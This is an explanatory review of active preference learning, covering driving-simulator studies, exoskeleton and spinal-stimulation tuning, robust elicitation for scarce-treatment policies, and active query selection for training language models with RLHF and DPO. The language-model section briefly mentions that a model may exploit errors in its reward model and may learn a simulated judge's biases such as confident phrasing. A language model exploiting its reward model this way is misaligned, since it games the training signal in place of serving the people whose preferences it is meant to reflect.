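In the example with three passengers, cautious and balanced are tied at 0.47 each after the answer "first" to query C. Suppose the maker then asks why, and the passenger says "because it braked more gently". With β = 1, a balanced passenger would give this reason with probability 0.60 and a cautious one with probability 0.09. Hearing the reason therefore raises the probability of balanced to 0.86 and lowers that of cautious to 0.13.

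In a driving simulator study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query. They could skip a question if unsure. The reward had seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and a preference for the right lane. Volume removal chose the questions from a pool of 7,000.

Each participant then saw ten new traffic situations, with one drive planned from each set of answers. They chose the drive based on feature queries 74 percent of the time. They also gave it significantly higher ratings for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency, and said they would be more willing to ride in the car. They rated the usefulness of the feature queries 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

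Both conditions had the same number of comparisons, but the one with feature queries required more answers because each query was an extra question. Basu and colleagues do not report how long the extra answers took. In a real car, the rides would take most of the time, so the conditions would be fairly evenly matched. With clips of a few seconds, participants might have answered many more plain comparisons in the time they spent on feature queries.

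In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues unexpectedly found that people's comparisons were more reliable when a feature query came with them. They measured reliability by the number that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, which rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, this increase raises the chance of choosing the better one from 69 to 94 percent.

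Thinking about their reasons may have helped people to choose, and participants believed that it did. But the learner also selected different pairs for the two conditions. With feature queries, it favoured drives that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare. If the easier pairs produced the benefit, a maker could get much of it just by avoiding pairs that differ in many features.

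Letting people skip feature queries improved learning in simulation. Basu and colleagues then gave the learner a model of when people would skip, so that it could avoid those questions. For the reward function they tested, the probability that the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones fell from about 0.9 to 0.23. They suspect that the skipping model interacts badly with volume removal. A more realistic model of the respondent can therefore still lead to worse questions.

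### Information per minute

A robot using the INQUIRE method chooses between several kinds of question by dividing each question's information gain by its cost and asking the one with the highest ratio. In the example, query C gains 0.48 bits and requires two five-minute drives, so it yields about 0.05 bits per minute. Asking for the reason afterwards gains a further 0.34 bits on average. If that takes half a minute, it yields 0.68 bits per minute, 14 times as much.

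Subtracting the cost from the gain requires the maker to decide how many dollars a bit is worth. Using a ratio avoids this, but it doesn't determine when to stop asking, because some question always has the highest ratio. It can also favour trivial questions. A question that takes one second and gains 0.02 bits has a better ratio than either of the two above, although the passenger would have to answer dozens of such questions to reveal much.

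*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a related rule among its baselines. For each task, a robot can ask about a preference, ask a person to demonstrate a skill, do the task itself or leave it to the person. The rule weighs what the robot would learn against the cost, using a scale factor to make them comparable. It bases the value of a preference question on the most informative answer instead of the average over possible answers. For query C, the value would be 0.72 bits instead of 0.48. A robot using this rule would therefore ask too often when the most informative answer is unlikely.

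### How long people take to answer

People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like the options about equally. A learner that records response times therefore gets extra information without asking more questions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies this idea to learning rewards that are weighted sums of features.

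The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of such choices in psychology, shows where the time helps most. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until one is far enough ahead. In its simplest form, it gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average time for a reward difference of d is

$$T(d)=T_0\,\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{d/2}$$

where T₀ is the average time when the options are equally good. Suppose that T₀ is ten seconds.

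| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better drive | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 2.2 | 90% | 7.3 seconds |
| 4.4 | 98.8% | 4.4 seconds |
| 8.8 | 99.98% | 2.3 seconds |

A learner that sees only the choices could hardly distinguish a difference of 4.4 from one of 8.8, since the person picks the better drive nearly every time in both cases. But the average response time falls by almost half from the smaller difference to the larger. Response times can therefore reveal how strong a preference is even when the question is so obvious that the choice alone provides almost no information.

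The learner then depends on a second assumption, about how preferences affect response times as well as answers. A respondent may also answer quickly out of carelessness or slowly because of a distraction. Some people are slower at everything, so the learner has to estimate T₀ for each person. After two five-minute rides, a passenger has probably decided before anyone asks, so response times seem better suited to short descriptions or pictures than to whole drives.

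### Questions during the drive

In the studies so far, people answered questions first and saw the resulting behaviour later. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let the car ask while it drives, but only when the answer could improve its next action. The value of a question is

$$\text{value}(Q)=\sum_a P(a\mid Q)\,\max_u\,\mathbb{E}_{w\mid a}[V(u,w)]\;-\;\max_u\,\mathbb{E}_w[V(u,w)]$$

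where a is an answer, u is an action such as slowing down, and V is the total reward that a person with weights w would get after that action. The car asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold c. This follows the description that Myers and colleagues give in words. Their printed formula takes the maximum inside the average, which would make every question worth exactly zero.

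Suppose the car comes up behind a slower one and can either brake or overtake on the right. A hurried passenger values overtaking at 10 and braking at 4, a cautious one values them at 2 and 8, and the car assigns equal probability to the two types. If the car doesn't ask, either action is worth 6 on average. If it asks and follows an answer that is correct 90 percent of the time, the average rises to 8.4, so the question is worth 2.4. On an empty road, both types of passenger would want the car to carry on, so the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the car is about which type it is carrying.

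Twenty-two people tried the system online. They gave their preferred lane and speed, then supervised five simulated drives with each of three methods, in random order and without knowing which was which. At each step, the car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Both baselines asked about the two actions that looked best, one at random times and the other whenever the car was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

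| | Asks when the answer is valuable | Asks when uncertain | Asks at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question asked again at the next step | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

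The value-based method did best on every measure, though not always by a clear margin. People rated it significantly higher than the random method on all five questionnaire statements, but significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on the statement about asking at important points. The differences in lane-keeping were smaller than the error margins. The speed result is stronger, but it includes only people who cared more about speed than about their lane.

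Myers and colleagues had tuned the methods in simulation to ask about equally often, so the number of questions is not very informative. The benefit came from asking at better moments. The uncertainty method was also a weak baseline, since more than 80 percent of its questions were immediate repeats. The answers apparently did little to reduce the uncertainty that had triggered the questions.

Myers and colleagues also varied the thresholds and plotted each method's score against the number of questions. The value-based method had the best curve in both driving and a task in which a robot arm pushed a block. A designer can use such a curve to decide how often the car should interrupt, but these curves come from simulated experts. It is still unknown how quickly real passengers would lose patience as the questions increased.

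The method assumes that the passenger answers immediately. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 125 metres while the passenger thinks for five seconds, and the gap in the next lane may have closed by then. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead. This might be practical on a motorway, but in city traffic the car would often need a safe default while it waits.

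Questions asked in quick succession can also be more annoying than the same questions spread over a journey. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost of interrupting is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds this cost. With four possible goals, the uncertainty is at most 2 bits. If the cost falls from 90 to 30 percent of that maximum, a robot with 1 bit of uncertainty would wait to ask until the cost dropped below 50 percent. But the rule compares the cost only with uncertainty, so the robot may ask even when the answer wouldn't change its next move. Combining the falling cost with the value of the answer would avoid both rapid questions and irrelevant ones.

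### Personal driving within fixed rules

A passenger may prefer something that the car must not do. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) give the example of drivers who would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than stop completely. Their learner adapts to preferences but never ranks such a drive above a lawful one.

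They write the traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time, such as "the car eventually stops before the sign and stays stopped". Each part of a rule has a margin m, which is positive if the drive satisfies that part with room to spare and negative if it doesn't. When all parts must hold, the score of a drive is its smallest weighted margin:

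$$\text{score}=\min_i\; w_i\,m_i,\qquad w_i>0$$

The learner can change only the weights. Suppose one drive stays 5 km/h below the speed limit and passes a pedestrian with 1 metre more than the required gap, while another stays 2 km/h below the limit and leaves 3 metres more than required. Each drive's score is the smaller of its two weighted margins. With equal weights of 1, the scores are 1 and 2, so the second drive ranks higher. If the weight on speed is 0.2, the scores are 1 and 0.4, and the first ranks higher. A drive that breaks the speed limit has a negative margin, which stays negative under any positive weight, so no set of answers can rank it above a lawful drive.

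Karagulle and colleagues tested this with eight people in each of two simulated scenarios, one with a stop sign and one with a pedestrian crossing. The participants were aged 25 to 35, and three quarters were men. Each compared 50 pairs of lawful drives that were different enough to tell apart. The researchers did not select the pairs actively. They trained each model on 35 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 15, using ten random splits.

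At the stop sign, the model predicted 77.0 percent of the held-out answers, compared with 75.7 percent for a Bradley-Terry model and 76.7 percent for a support vector machine. At the crossing, it predicted 91.4 percent, and the other two predicted 88.4 and 88.7 percent. The fixed rules thus did not reduce accuracy, at least when all the options are lawful.

For one participant at the stop sign, the researchers also paired lawful drives with simulated violations. After training on lawful drives alone, the Bradley-Terry model ranked the lawful drive higher in only 40 percent of pairs and the support vector machine in 31 percent, both below chance. Adding 50 examples of violations to the training data raised these figures to 87 and 100 percent. The new model scored 100 percent with or without the added examples, as is mathematically guaranteed.

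A simpler system could match that last result by deleting every unlawful drive and letting the Bradley-Terry model rank the rest. The formula has the further advantage that engineers can pass it directly to software that builds a controller from rules. In both systems, people never have to judge a dangerous drive, but someone has to write the rules in advance. This works for stop signs, but no traffic code defines when a gap feels too tight, so the car's maker would still have to learn that limit from passengers.

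Karagulle and colleagues observe that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming. They did not measure fatigue, and they had participants in the stop-sign scenario go through the set twice to check their consistency. Still, if 50 comparisons are near the limit for one sitting, the 70 queries in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study are too many. The models' predictions were also less accurate for people who answered less consistently, so questions beyond that limit may give the learner little information. Karagulle and colleagues plan to add active selection for this reason.

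### Small samples and simulated cars

In several of these studies, each participant tried every method, so differences between people largely cancel and small samples become more useful. Ten people are still few, though. If each voted once between two methods, a nine-to-one split would be statistically significant, but eight to two would not. The 74 percent in the feature-query study comes from about a hundred choices, but one student's ten choices all reflect the same two learned reward functions, so they are not independent evidence.

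Small samples can also miss whole groups of passengers. If one person in ten has an unusual attitude to risk, a study with ten participants has a 35 percent chance of including no such person, and a study with 22 has a 10 percent chance. Students and people around thirty may also differ from the elderly passengers who could benefit most from a self-driving car.

The instructions given to participants may matter more than the sample size. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features beforehand so that they would answer consistently, and Myers and colleagues told people to express consistent preferences. These steps are reasonable when testing an algorithm, but they encourage the behaviour that the learner assumes. Active selection did badly in simulation when respondents changed their minds or weighed things differently from one question to the next, and a study that discourages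 such behaviour can't show how common it is.

These studies also compare active questions with random ones less directly than the simulations do. Bıyık and colleagues compared two active rules, Basu and colleagues compared two kinds of question, and the batch study had only one condition. Myers and colleagues included a random method, but it chose when to ask at random and still asked about the two most promising actions. The four studies therefore provide little direct evidence that a learner finds out more about real people from actively chosen questions than from random ones from the same pool.

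A simulated car also leaves out most of what makes a ride comfortable. People in front of a screen don't feel the braking, and a crash can't hurt them. The participant who preferred a collision to leaving the road might well answer differently in a real car. Experience can also change preferences about driving style. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people expected to want a car that drove like them but preferred a more defensive one.

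A more convincing test would have the same passengers answer both random and active questions, then ride in the resulting cars on new roads on another day. If three quarters of passengers truly preferred the car trained on active questions, about 30 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. If only 60 percent preferred it, the study would need about 190 participants for the same chance.

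## Studies in medicine

When clinicians tune a walking machine or an electric current in the spine, people must try each setting to judge it, whereas they can judge a simulated car from a video clip. Each query is a physical trial that takes minutes or even a day, and it may hurt. Questions about scarce treatment, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, can be answered in seconds, but other people bear the consequences if the learner draws the wrong conclusion.

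### Walking in an exoskeleton

Atalante, a motorised leg frame made by Wandercraft, moves the legs of people who cannot walk. Its engineers can compute a library of stable gaits in advance, but they don't know which ones are comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues measured how much energy wearers used and found that it gave no information about which gaits they preferred, because the machine does the work of walking.

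With their learner, CoSpar, wearers instead compare each gait with the one before. CoSpar chooses gaits by Thompson sampling, which mostly avoids gaits the wearer is likely to dislike. Wearers had trouble remembering more than two gaits at once, so they compare each walk only with the ones just before and after it. Twenty walks give up to 19 comparisons this way, whereas separate pairs would give ten.

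After each walk, the wearer can also suggest a correction, such as a slightly longer step. CoSpar records this as an extra comparison in which the suggested gait beats the one just walked. The wearer can suggest a small or large change in either direction, or no change, so a suggestion about step length can provide up to 2.3 bits without any more walking. Because the wearer hasn't tried the suggested gait, CoSpar can give suggestions less weight than real comparisons. In simulations, suggestions improved learning in every version tested.

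Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then walked with the step lengths that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them without knowing the ratings. All three people's rankings matched CoSpar's, which would happen by guessing once in 216 times. Since the three gaits were far apart in CoSpar's ratings, the match shows that CoSpar found the right region, but not that it found the best step length.

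*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six parameters, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. With ten values for each, there are a million gaits, too many to re-estimate after every answer. Their version, LineCoSpar, draws a random line through the gait with the highest current estimate, then estimates only the gaits on that line and those that already have feedback. Even at the 30th trial, that is at most 68 gaits.

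Six able-bodied volunteers each did 30 trials in about an hour, after an hour of setup. They then compared the learner's best gait with four random ones, without being told that the learning had ended. Four volunteers preferred the learner's gait in all four comparisons, another preferred it in three, and the last preferred it in one. If a person's preferences are consistent, a random gait would beat four other random gaits one time in five, so at least four of six people would prefer it every time by chance in about 2 percent of cases. But neither study compared the learner's choice with one based on randomly selected trials, so neither shows how many trials active selection saved.

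The volunteers also differed from one another more than most participants in the driving studies did. A measure of static balance, which favours keeping the body's weight over the feet, correctly predicted all of one walker's validation comparisons. A measure that favours the opposite style correctly predicted only 12.5 percent of that walker's comparisons, but all of those made by two other walkers. These figures come from very few comparisons, but they suggest that no single default gait would suit everyone.

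Able-bodied volunteers are convenient for testing an algorithm, but Tucker and colleagues expect the device's intended users, people with paralysed legs, to have different preferences. Someone with no feeling in their legs may judge a gait by different criteria. Finding a wearer's favourite gait also reveals little about why they like it. *POLAR* (2022), a paper on a software toolbox, describes later Atalante experiments that aimed for information gain instead, to map each wearer's preferences across the gaits.

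### Sharing one trial among many settings

Electrodes implanted over the spinal cord can help some people with paralysed legs stand. An array has 16 electrodes, and each can be positive, negative or off, which gives about 43 million patterns. The best pattern varies between patients. Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, used clinical knowledge to reduce the number of patterns to between 1,000 and 10,000, but they could run only hundreds of trials.

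The learner, CorrDuel, is a dueling bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly compares two options and gradually concentrates on the winners. The respondents were clinicians who watched the patient try to stand, because neither motion capture nor recordings of muscle activity gave a satisfactory score.

Most dueling bandits update only the two options they compare. CorrDuel also updates similar patterns, and it measures similarity, r, by the correlation between the electric fields that the patterns produce. If pattern i beats pattern j, a third pattern k gets credit for

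$$\text{comparisons}=\frac{r_{ik}+r_{jk}}{1+r_{ij}},\qquad \text{wins}=\text{comparisons}\times\frac{\ln r_{jk}}{\ln r_{ik}+\ln r_{jk}}$$

For example, suppose pattern k has a similarity of 0.9 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, and the winner and loser have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. CorrDuel then credits k with one comparison and 0.92 wins, almost as if k had won the trial. It removes a pattern when its win rate is clearly lower than another's, and picks the next pair at random from those that remain. It saves comparisons by sharing results and removing losers, not by scoring each possible query.

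This only works if similar electric fields help the patient to a similar degree. If they don't, CorrDuel may remove a good pattern because its neighbours did badly, without trying it.

Two patients took part in 414 comparisons. Each trial lasted about five minutes, so even one new trial per comparison would take more than 34 hours in total. For one patient, CorrDuel's final set contained every pattern that clinicians had found by hand, along with others that worked well. Sui and colleagues conclude that CorrDuel did no worse than specialised physicians. However, clinicians supplied both the comparisons and the benchmark, and CorrDuel was the only algorithm tried on the patients.

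### Testing only settings believed to be safe

Some stimulation patterns are painful or could set back a patient's rehabilitation. Lindner and colleagues could let their learner try unacceptable cars because they ran the trials in simulation, but a patient needs protection during the questioning too. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with StageOpt, which tests a setting only if earlier results indicate that it is safe.

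StageOpt starts with a few settings that are known to be safe. It assumes that each setting has a safety score, which must be at least h, and that the score changes by no more than L for each unit of distance between settings. If the trials so far show that setting x scores at least ℓ(x), then another setting x′ is safe if

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h$$

where d is the distance between the two settings.

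Suppose the settings lie in a row, the limit is 0, and the score can change by at most 1 from one setting to the next. If trials show that the first setting scores at least 2.5, the second must score at least 1.5 and the third at least 0.5, so both are safe. The fourth might score −0.5, so the learner can't try it yet. If it tests the third and finds a score of at least 1.6, it can move on to the fourth.

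In its first stage, StageOpt expands the safe region by testing the setting with the most uncertain score among the safe settings whose results could add new ones to the region. In the second stage, it looks for the most effective setting inside the region and can use comparisons between successive trials to find it. The safety score has to be a number, however, because comparisons are not enough to locate a limit.

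Sui and colleagues proved that, with any chosen probability below one, StageOpt never tests an unsafe setting and still finds the whole region that it can reach safely. The proof needs a valid limit, L, on how fast safety can change. If L is too small, StageOpt may test an unsafe setting, and if L is too large, it moves in needlessly small steps. Because L is hard to estimate, they also describe a version that relies only on the confidence intervals of a Gaussian process.

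Because it is cautious, StageOpt may also never reach the best setting if a strip of unsafe settings separates it from the starting region. Lindner and colleagues' learner got stuck in the same way when it could ask only about acceptable options.

In the clinical test, one patient with paralysis of all four limbs did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks with a 32-channel electrode array. StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region. After about 400, its settings clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice.

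Those figures suggest that caution accounted for most of the trials, but they don't show how many trials it added, because a learner without safety limits would also have needed trials to explore, and nobody tested one on the patient. The simulations compared StageOpt only with other cautious methods. StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as its predecessor SafeOpt, which mixes the two stages, and found good settings sooner.

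Even if the trials were independent, zero unsafe patterns in 564 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 percent. The comparison with the physicians is also uncertain. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response doesn't change, but ten weeks of grip practice might improve the results of any setting. This problem is common in the field. According to the review *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*, most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled case reports and case series in which patients also trained intensively.

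### One setting a day

Patients can also judge stimulation by using it in daily life. *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation* (Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the E-STAND trial, in which five people with spinal cord injuries used one setting each day at home. Each evening, they said whether they preferred that day's setting to the previous day's. The learner varied the frequency and width of the pulses.

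Clinicians could load at most 15 settings into the stimulator at each visit, and visits were 30 to 45 days apart. The learner therefore had to choose its queries a month ahead and could revise its plan only about a dozen times. When a batch had nine settings for movement, usually six were new and three had worked well before, so that patients didn't spend the whole month on untested ones. A calendar set the order so that the most promising settings were compared with each other and with all the rest, and no days went to comparing two weak ones.

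Patients controlled the strength of the current themselves. It ranged from 2.9 to 16 milliamps in *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, which describes the same home procedure. This control gives patients some protection from discomfort even if the learner's assumptions are wrong. But it may also add noise, since the same frequency and pulse width can feel different at another strength.

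To check the learned preferences, Zhao and colleagues had the patients compare 9 or 10 earlier settings in a row, then repeat the series in a different order. The models correctly predicted 62 of 96 answers. Guessing would do at least that well about 0.3 percent of the time, but for one patient the models were wrong more often than right. The test may have been unusually hard, because patients judged each setting by a 30-second leg exercise, while the models had learned from judgements of whole days.

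Average accuracy rose from 66 to 72 percent when only comparisons involving a patient's four top-rated settings were counted. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the learner having tested those settings more often. Testing them more often is a sensible use of a patient's days if the aim is to find a good setting, but it makes the learner's estimates less certain for settings the patient might need later.

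Patients' needs seem to change over time. Scores for leg movement rose for about seven months and then fell, perhaps because patients had moved on from large movements to finer control, which the score measured poorly. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review, also warns that patients' conditions and needs change.

Small differences between settings are also hard to detect. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) reports simulations in which standard methods did not reliably find the best setting when the effect was smaller than 0.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. If two settings differ by that much, the better one gives the better result in only 58 percent of comparisons. With one comparison a day, a patient would need months to tell them apart.

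### Choosing a policy for scarce treatment

When answers guide the treatment of other people, a learner may need to protect them from a bad guess about the respondent's values. Vayanos, Ye and McElfresh (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, do this without giving probabilities to possible preferences. Their learner keeps every set of weights that is consistent with the answers so far and recommends the option with the best worst case. It chooses queries for the same purpose:

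$$\max_Q\ \min_a\ \max_x\ \min_{w\,\in\,W(Q,a)}\ w^\top x$$

Here x is a policy, and W(Q, a) is the set of weights that remain possible if the respondent gives answer a to query Q. Read from right to left, the formula takes the worst possible weights for each policy, then the policy that does best under its own worst weights, then the least helpful answer to each query, and finally the query with the best result under that answer.

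Suppose a hospital is considering three policies for scarce ventilators, and the respondent weights survival by w and equal access by 1 − w. A survival-first policy scores 10 on survival and 0 on access, a lottery scores 0 and 10, and a mixed policy scores 4 on both. Their values to the respondent are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Before the respondent answers any questions, the mixed policy is the cautious choice, because either of the others could be worth nothing to them.

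| Question | Guaranteed value | Largest possible regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | – |
| Survival first or lottery? | 5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Survival first or mixed? | 4 | 2 | 0.97 bits |

The last column assumes that all values of w are equally likely and that the respondent makes no mistakes. The two questions have nearly the same information gain. The first is clearly better under the worst-case rule, since either answer to it would raise the guaranteed value to 5, while the answer "survival first" to the second question would leave it at 4.

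Vayanos and colleagues also offer a version that minimises the largest possible regret. In the example, the first question reduces that regret to zero because it always reveals the respondent's favourite policy. The guaranteed value rises only from 4 to 5, because a respondent who weighs survival and access equally would value even the best policy at 5.

Worst-case methods don't require anyone to decide how likely different moral views are. But a view almost nobody holds can determine the recommendation as long as it remains possible.

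Like Xie and colleagues' voting method, this one has a parameter that sets how much inconsistency to allow. If people may choose the wrong policy when the two differ in value by at most 1 unit, choosing "survival first" over the lottery shows only that w is at least 0.45, so the guaranteed value is 4.5. If the limit is 2 units, the guaranteed value falls to 4, which is no better than without the question.

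Vayanos and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than existing methods in tests on synthetic data. They also show how an agency could use it to choose a policy for allocating housing to homeless people. Johnston and colleagues (2023) tested the method with real respondents in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. Workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, and the algorithm again modelled each person's values as a weighted sum.

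The guarantee applies only to the values of the person who answers. A hospital needs one policy for everybody, so if one respondent cares only about survival and another only about equal access, the hospital has to decide how to combine their answers. The guarantee also does not cover considerations missing from the policies' listed attributes.

### Whether people repeat their moral choices

The worst-case method allows for inconsistent answers but still assumes that one fixed set of weights lies behind them. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether preferences are this stable by giving people the same kidney-allocation choices in several sessions. Keswani and colleagues reproduce one of the questions. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependants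 and has waited one year. Both would gain 25 years of life.

Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were unstable across sessions. They warn that a system trained on such answers may make decisions that don't match people's moral values. Keswani and colleagues had only simulated such instability, and found that active learners lost their advantage when respondents changed their weights.

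The harm from inconsistent answers depends on why people change them. Suppose someone gives a different answer to 15 percent of repeated questions because of independent slips. Each answer then matches the person's settled view about 92 percent of the time, and a majority of three answers matches it 98 percent of the time. Asking each question three times would triple the number of queries but fix most of the errors. If the person's view has changed, a majority vote only mixes old values with new ones.

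*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes collecting kidney-allocation preferences repeatedly over time, to separate deeply held views from fleeting judgements. An active learner might never repeat a question once it has little uncertainty about the answer, so a designer would have to schedule the repeats. They should be days apart, so that people don't just remember their first answer.

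## Experiments on language models

Patients in the spinal stimulation trials gave one answer a day, whereas a language-model developer can buy answers for about a dollar each but needs thousands. The developer can always create more queries, because the model can write new responses to any prompt. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs for an active learner to choose from, and much of the work of choosing is computation.

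### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers can use comparisons to train a language model in two ways. In the older method, they take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small head that produces one number, the reward. They adjust this reward model until the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded answers a high probability. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model instead of improving.

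Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical result: for any reward function, the best model under that penalty has a known formula, which can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here π is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. The last term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. If β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × ln 8 = 0.21, so the model predicts this preference with probability 0.55. DPO keeps adjusting the model to make the recorded answers more probable.

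A learner can choose the prompts, the pairs of responses or the annotators. Gleave and Irving published an early test of uncertainty-based selection for language models in 2022. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) classes their method as a heuristic, as opposed to a method with a theoretical guarantee. In the training experiments below, the learner chooses response pairs and sometimes prompts, but never annotators.

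### A tenfold saving with simulated answers

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a much larger saving than the factors of two to five they cite from earlier work. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. They then trained it on up to 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64, on subjects such as coding, science and summarisation. The model generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and a simulated respondent compared two of them. After each batch, they updated both the reward model and the language model.

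To choose the two responses, the learner used a reward model with 100 extra heads. The heads share one large network, so together they add less than 5 percent to its size. Each combines a small random network that never changes with another that learns from the answers, which keeps the heads from all making the same predictions. The learner asks about the pair for which their predictions vary most:

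$$\max_{y,y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_z\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x,z)\big]$$

where z is the number of the head. If the three types of passenger were three heads, the variance would be 0.107 for query A, 0 for query B and 0.142 for query C, which is the same order as for information gain. Unlike a count of votes, the variance also reflects how confident each head is.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which nearly repeats query B. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and choosing between them shows which reading of the comment the respondent prefers.

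This learner needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match offline training on 200,000. At $1.30 per answer, that would reduce the labour cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000. But the four learners in the experiment show that offline training differs from this learner in more than how it chooses queries.

| Learner | When it updates | Which two responses it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After collecting all the answers | Two random responses from the starting model |
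| Periodic | Every 25,600 answers, retraining from scratch | Two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | Every 64 answers | Two at random out of sixteen from the current model |
| Information-directed | Every 64 answers | The two out of sixteen on which the heads disagree most |

Comparing the offline and online learners shows how much continual updating helps, and comparing the online and information-directed learners shows how much the choice of queries helps. Asghari and colleagues plot all four learners and call both gains enormous, but the only number they give, the tenfold saving, combines the two. A developer whose system already updates continually can't tell from it how many answers better queries would save. The periodic learner doesn't help separate the gains at 20,000 answers, because it hasn't made its first update by then.

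Part of the gain from continual updating comes from a change to the training rule. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got rapidly worse. In the basic rule, the training signal for a response is its predicted probability of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70 percent chance gets +0.2 and its opponent gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to every signal, so a constant of 0.05 would change these to +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse in performance, and they didn't have to lower the learning rate. The online learners also get more training from each answer. After every batch, the reward model ranks responses to 64 new prompts that nobody has judged, and the language model learns from those rankings.

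Continual updating requires fast answers. Collecting 20,000 answers in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If batches arrived weekly, as Lambert describes, this would take six years. If 64 annotators worked at the same time and took seven minutes per comparison, it would take about 36 hours, plus the computing time between rounds.

### One simulator as respondent and judge

The simulated respondent was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human preferences. It gave every answer during training and also produced the final scores by comparing each trained model's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a learner comes to produce responses this reward model prefers. If the reward model has a bias that people don't share, such as favoring confident phrasing, a learner that picks it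 up will score higher.

Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is large enough to have preferences more complex than anything the smaller model can represent. This is an improvement on simulated respondents whose reward function has the same form as the learner's. However, the simulator draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes. The simulation also leaves out fatigue and changing standards, and it represents a single respondent rather than many people with different values.

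The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates, where n is the number of answers and a and b are constants for each learner. They then projected that one million answers with the new method would match one billion with offline training. No run went beyond 200,000 answers, so the projection extends the new method's curve by a factor of five and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

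The 1,000-fold saving at one million answers is a forecast, and small errors in b have a large effect on it. For the saving to grow that much from 10-fold at 20,000 answers, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.9, the saving at one million answers would be about 340-fold. The 10-fold saving was observed, at least with this simulator.

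### Random queries in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of query choice by comparing active and random learners that were otherwise the same. Both used online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses and then trains on the answers. The experiments covered four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and three tasks: being harmless, being helpful and following instructions.

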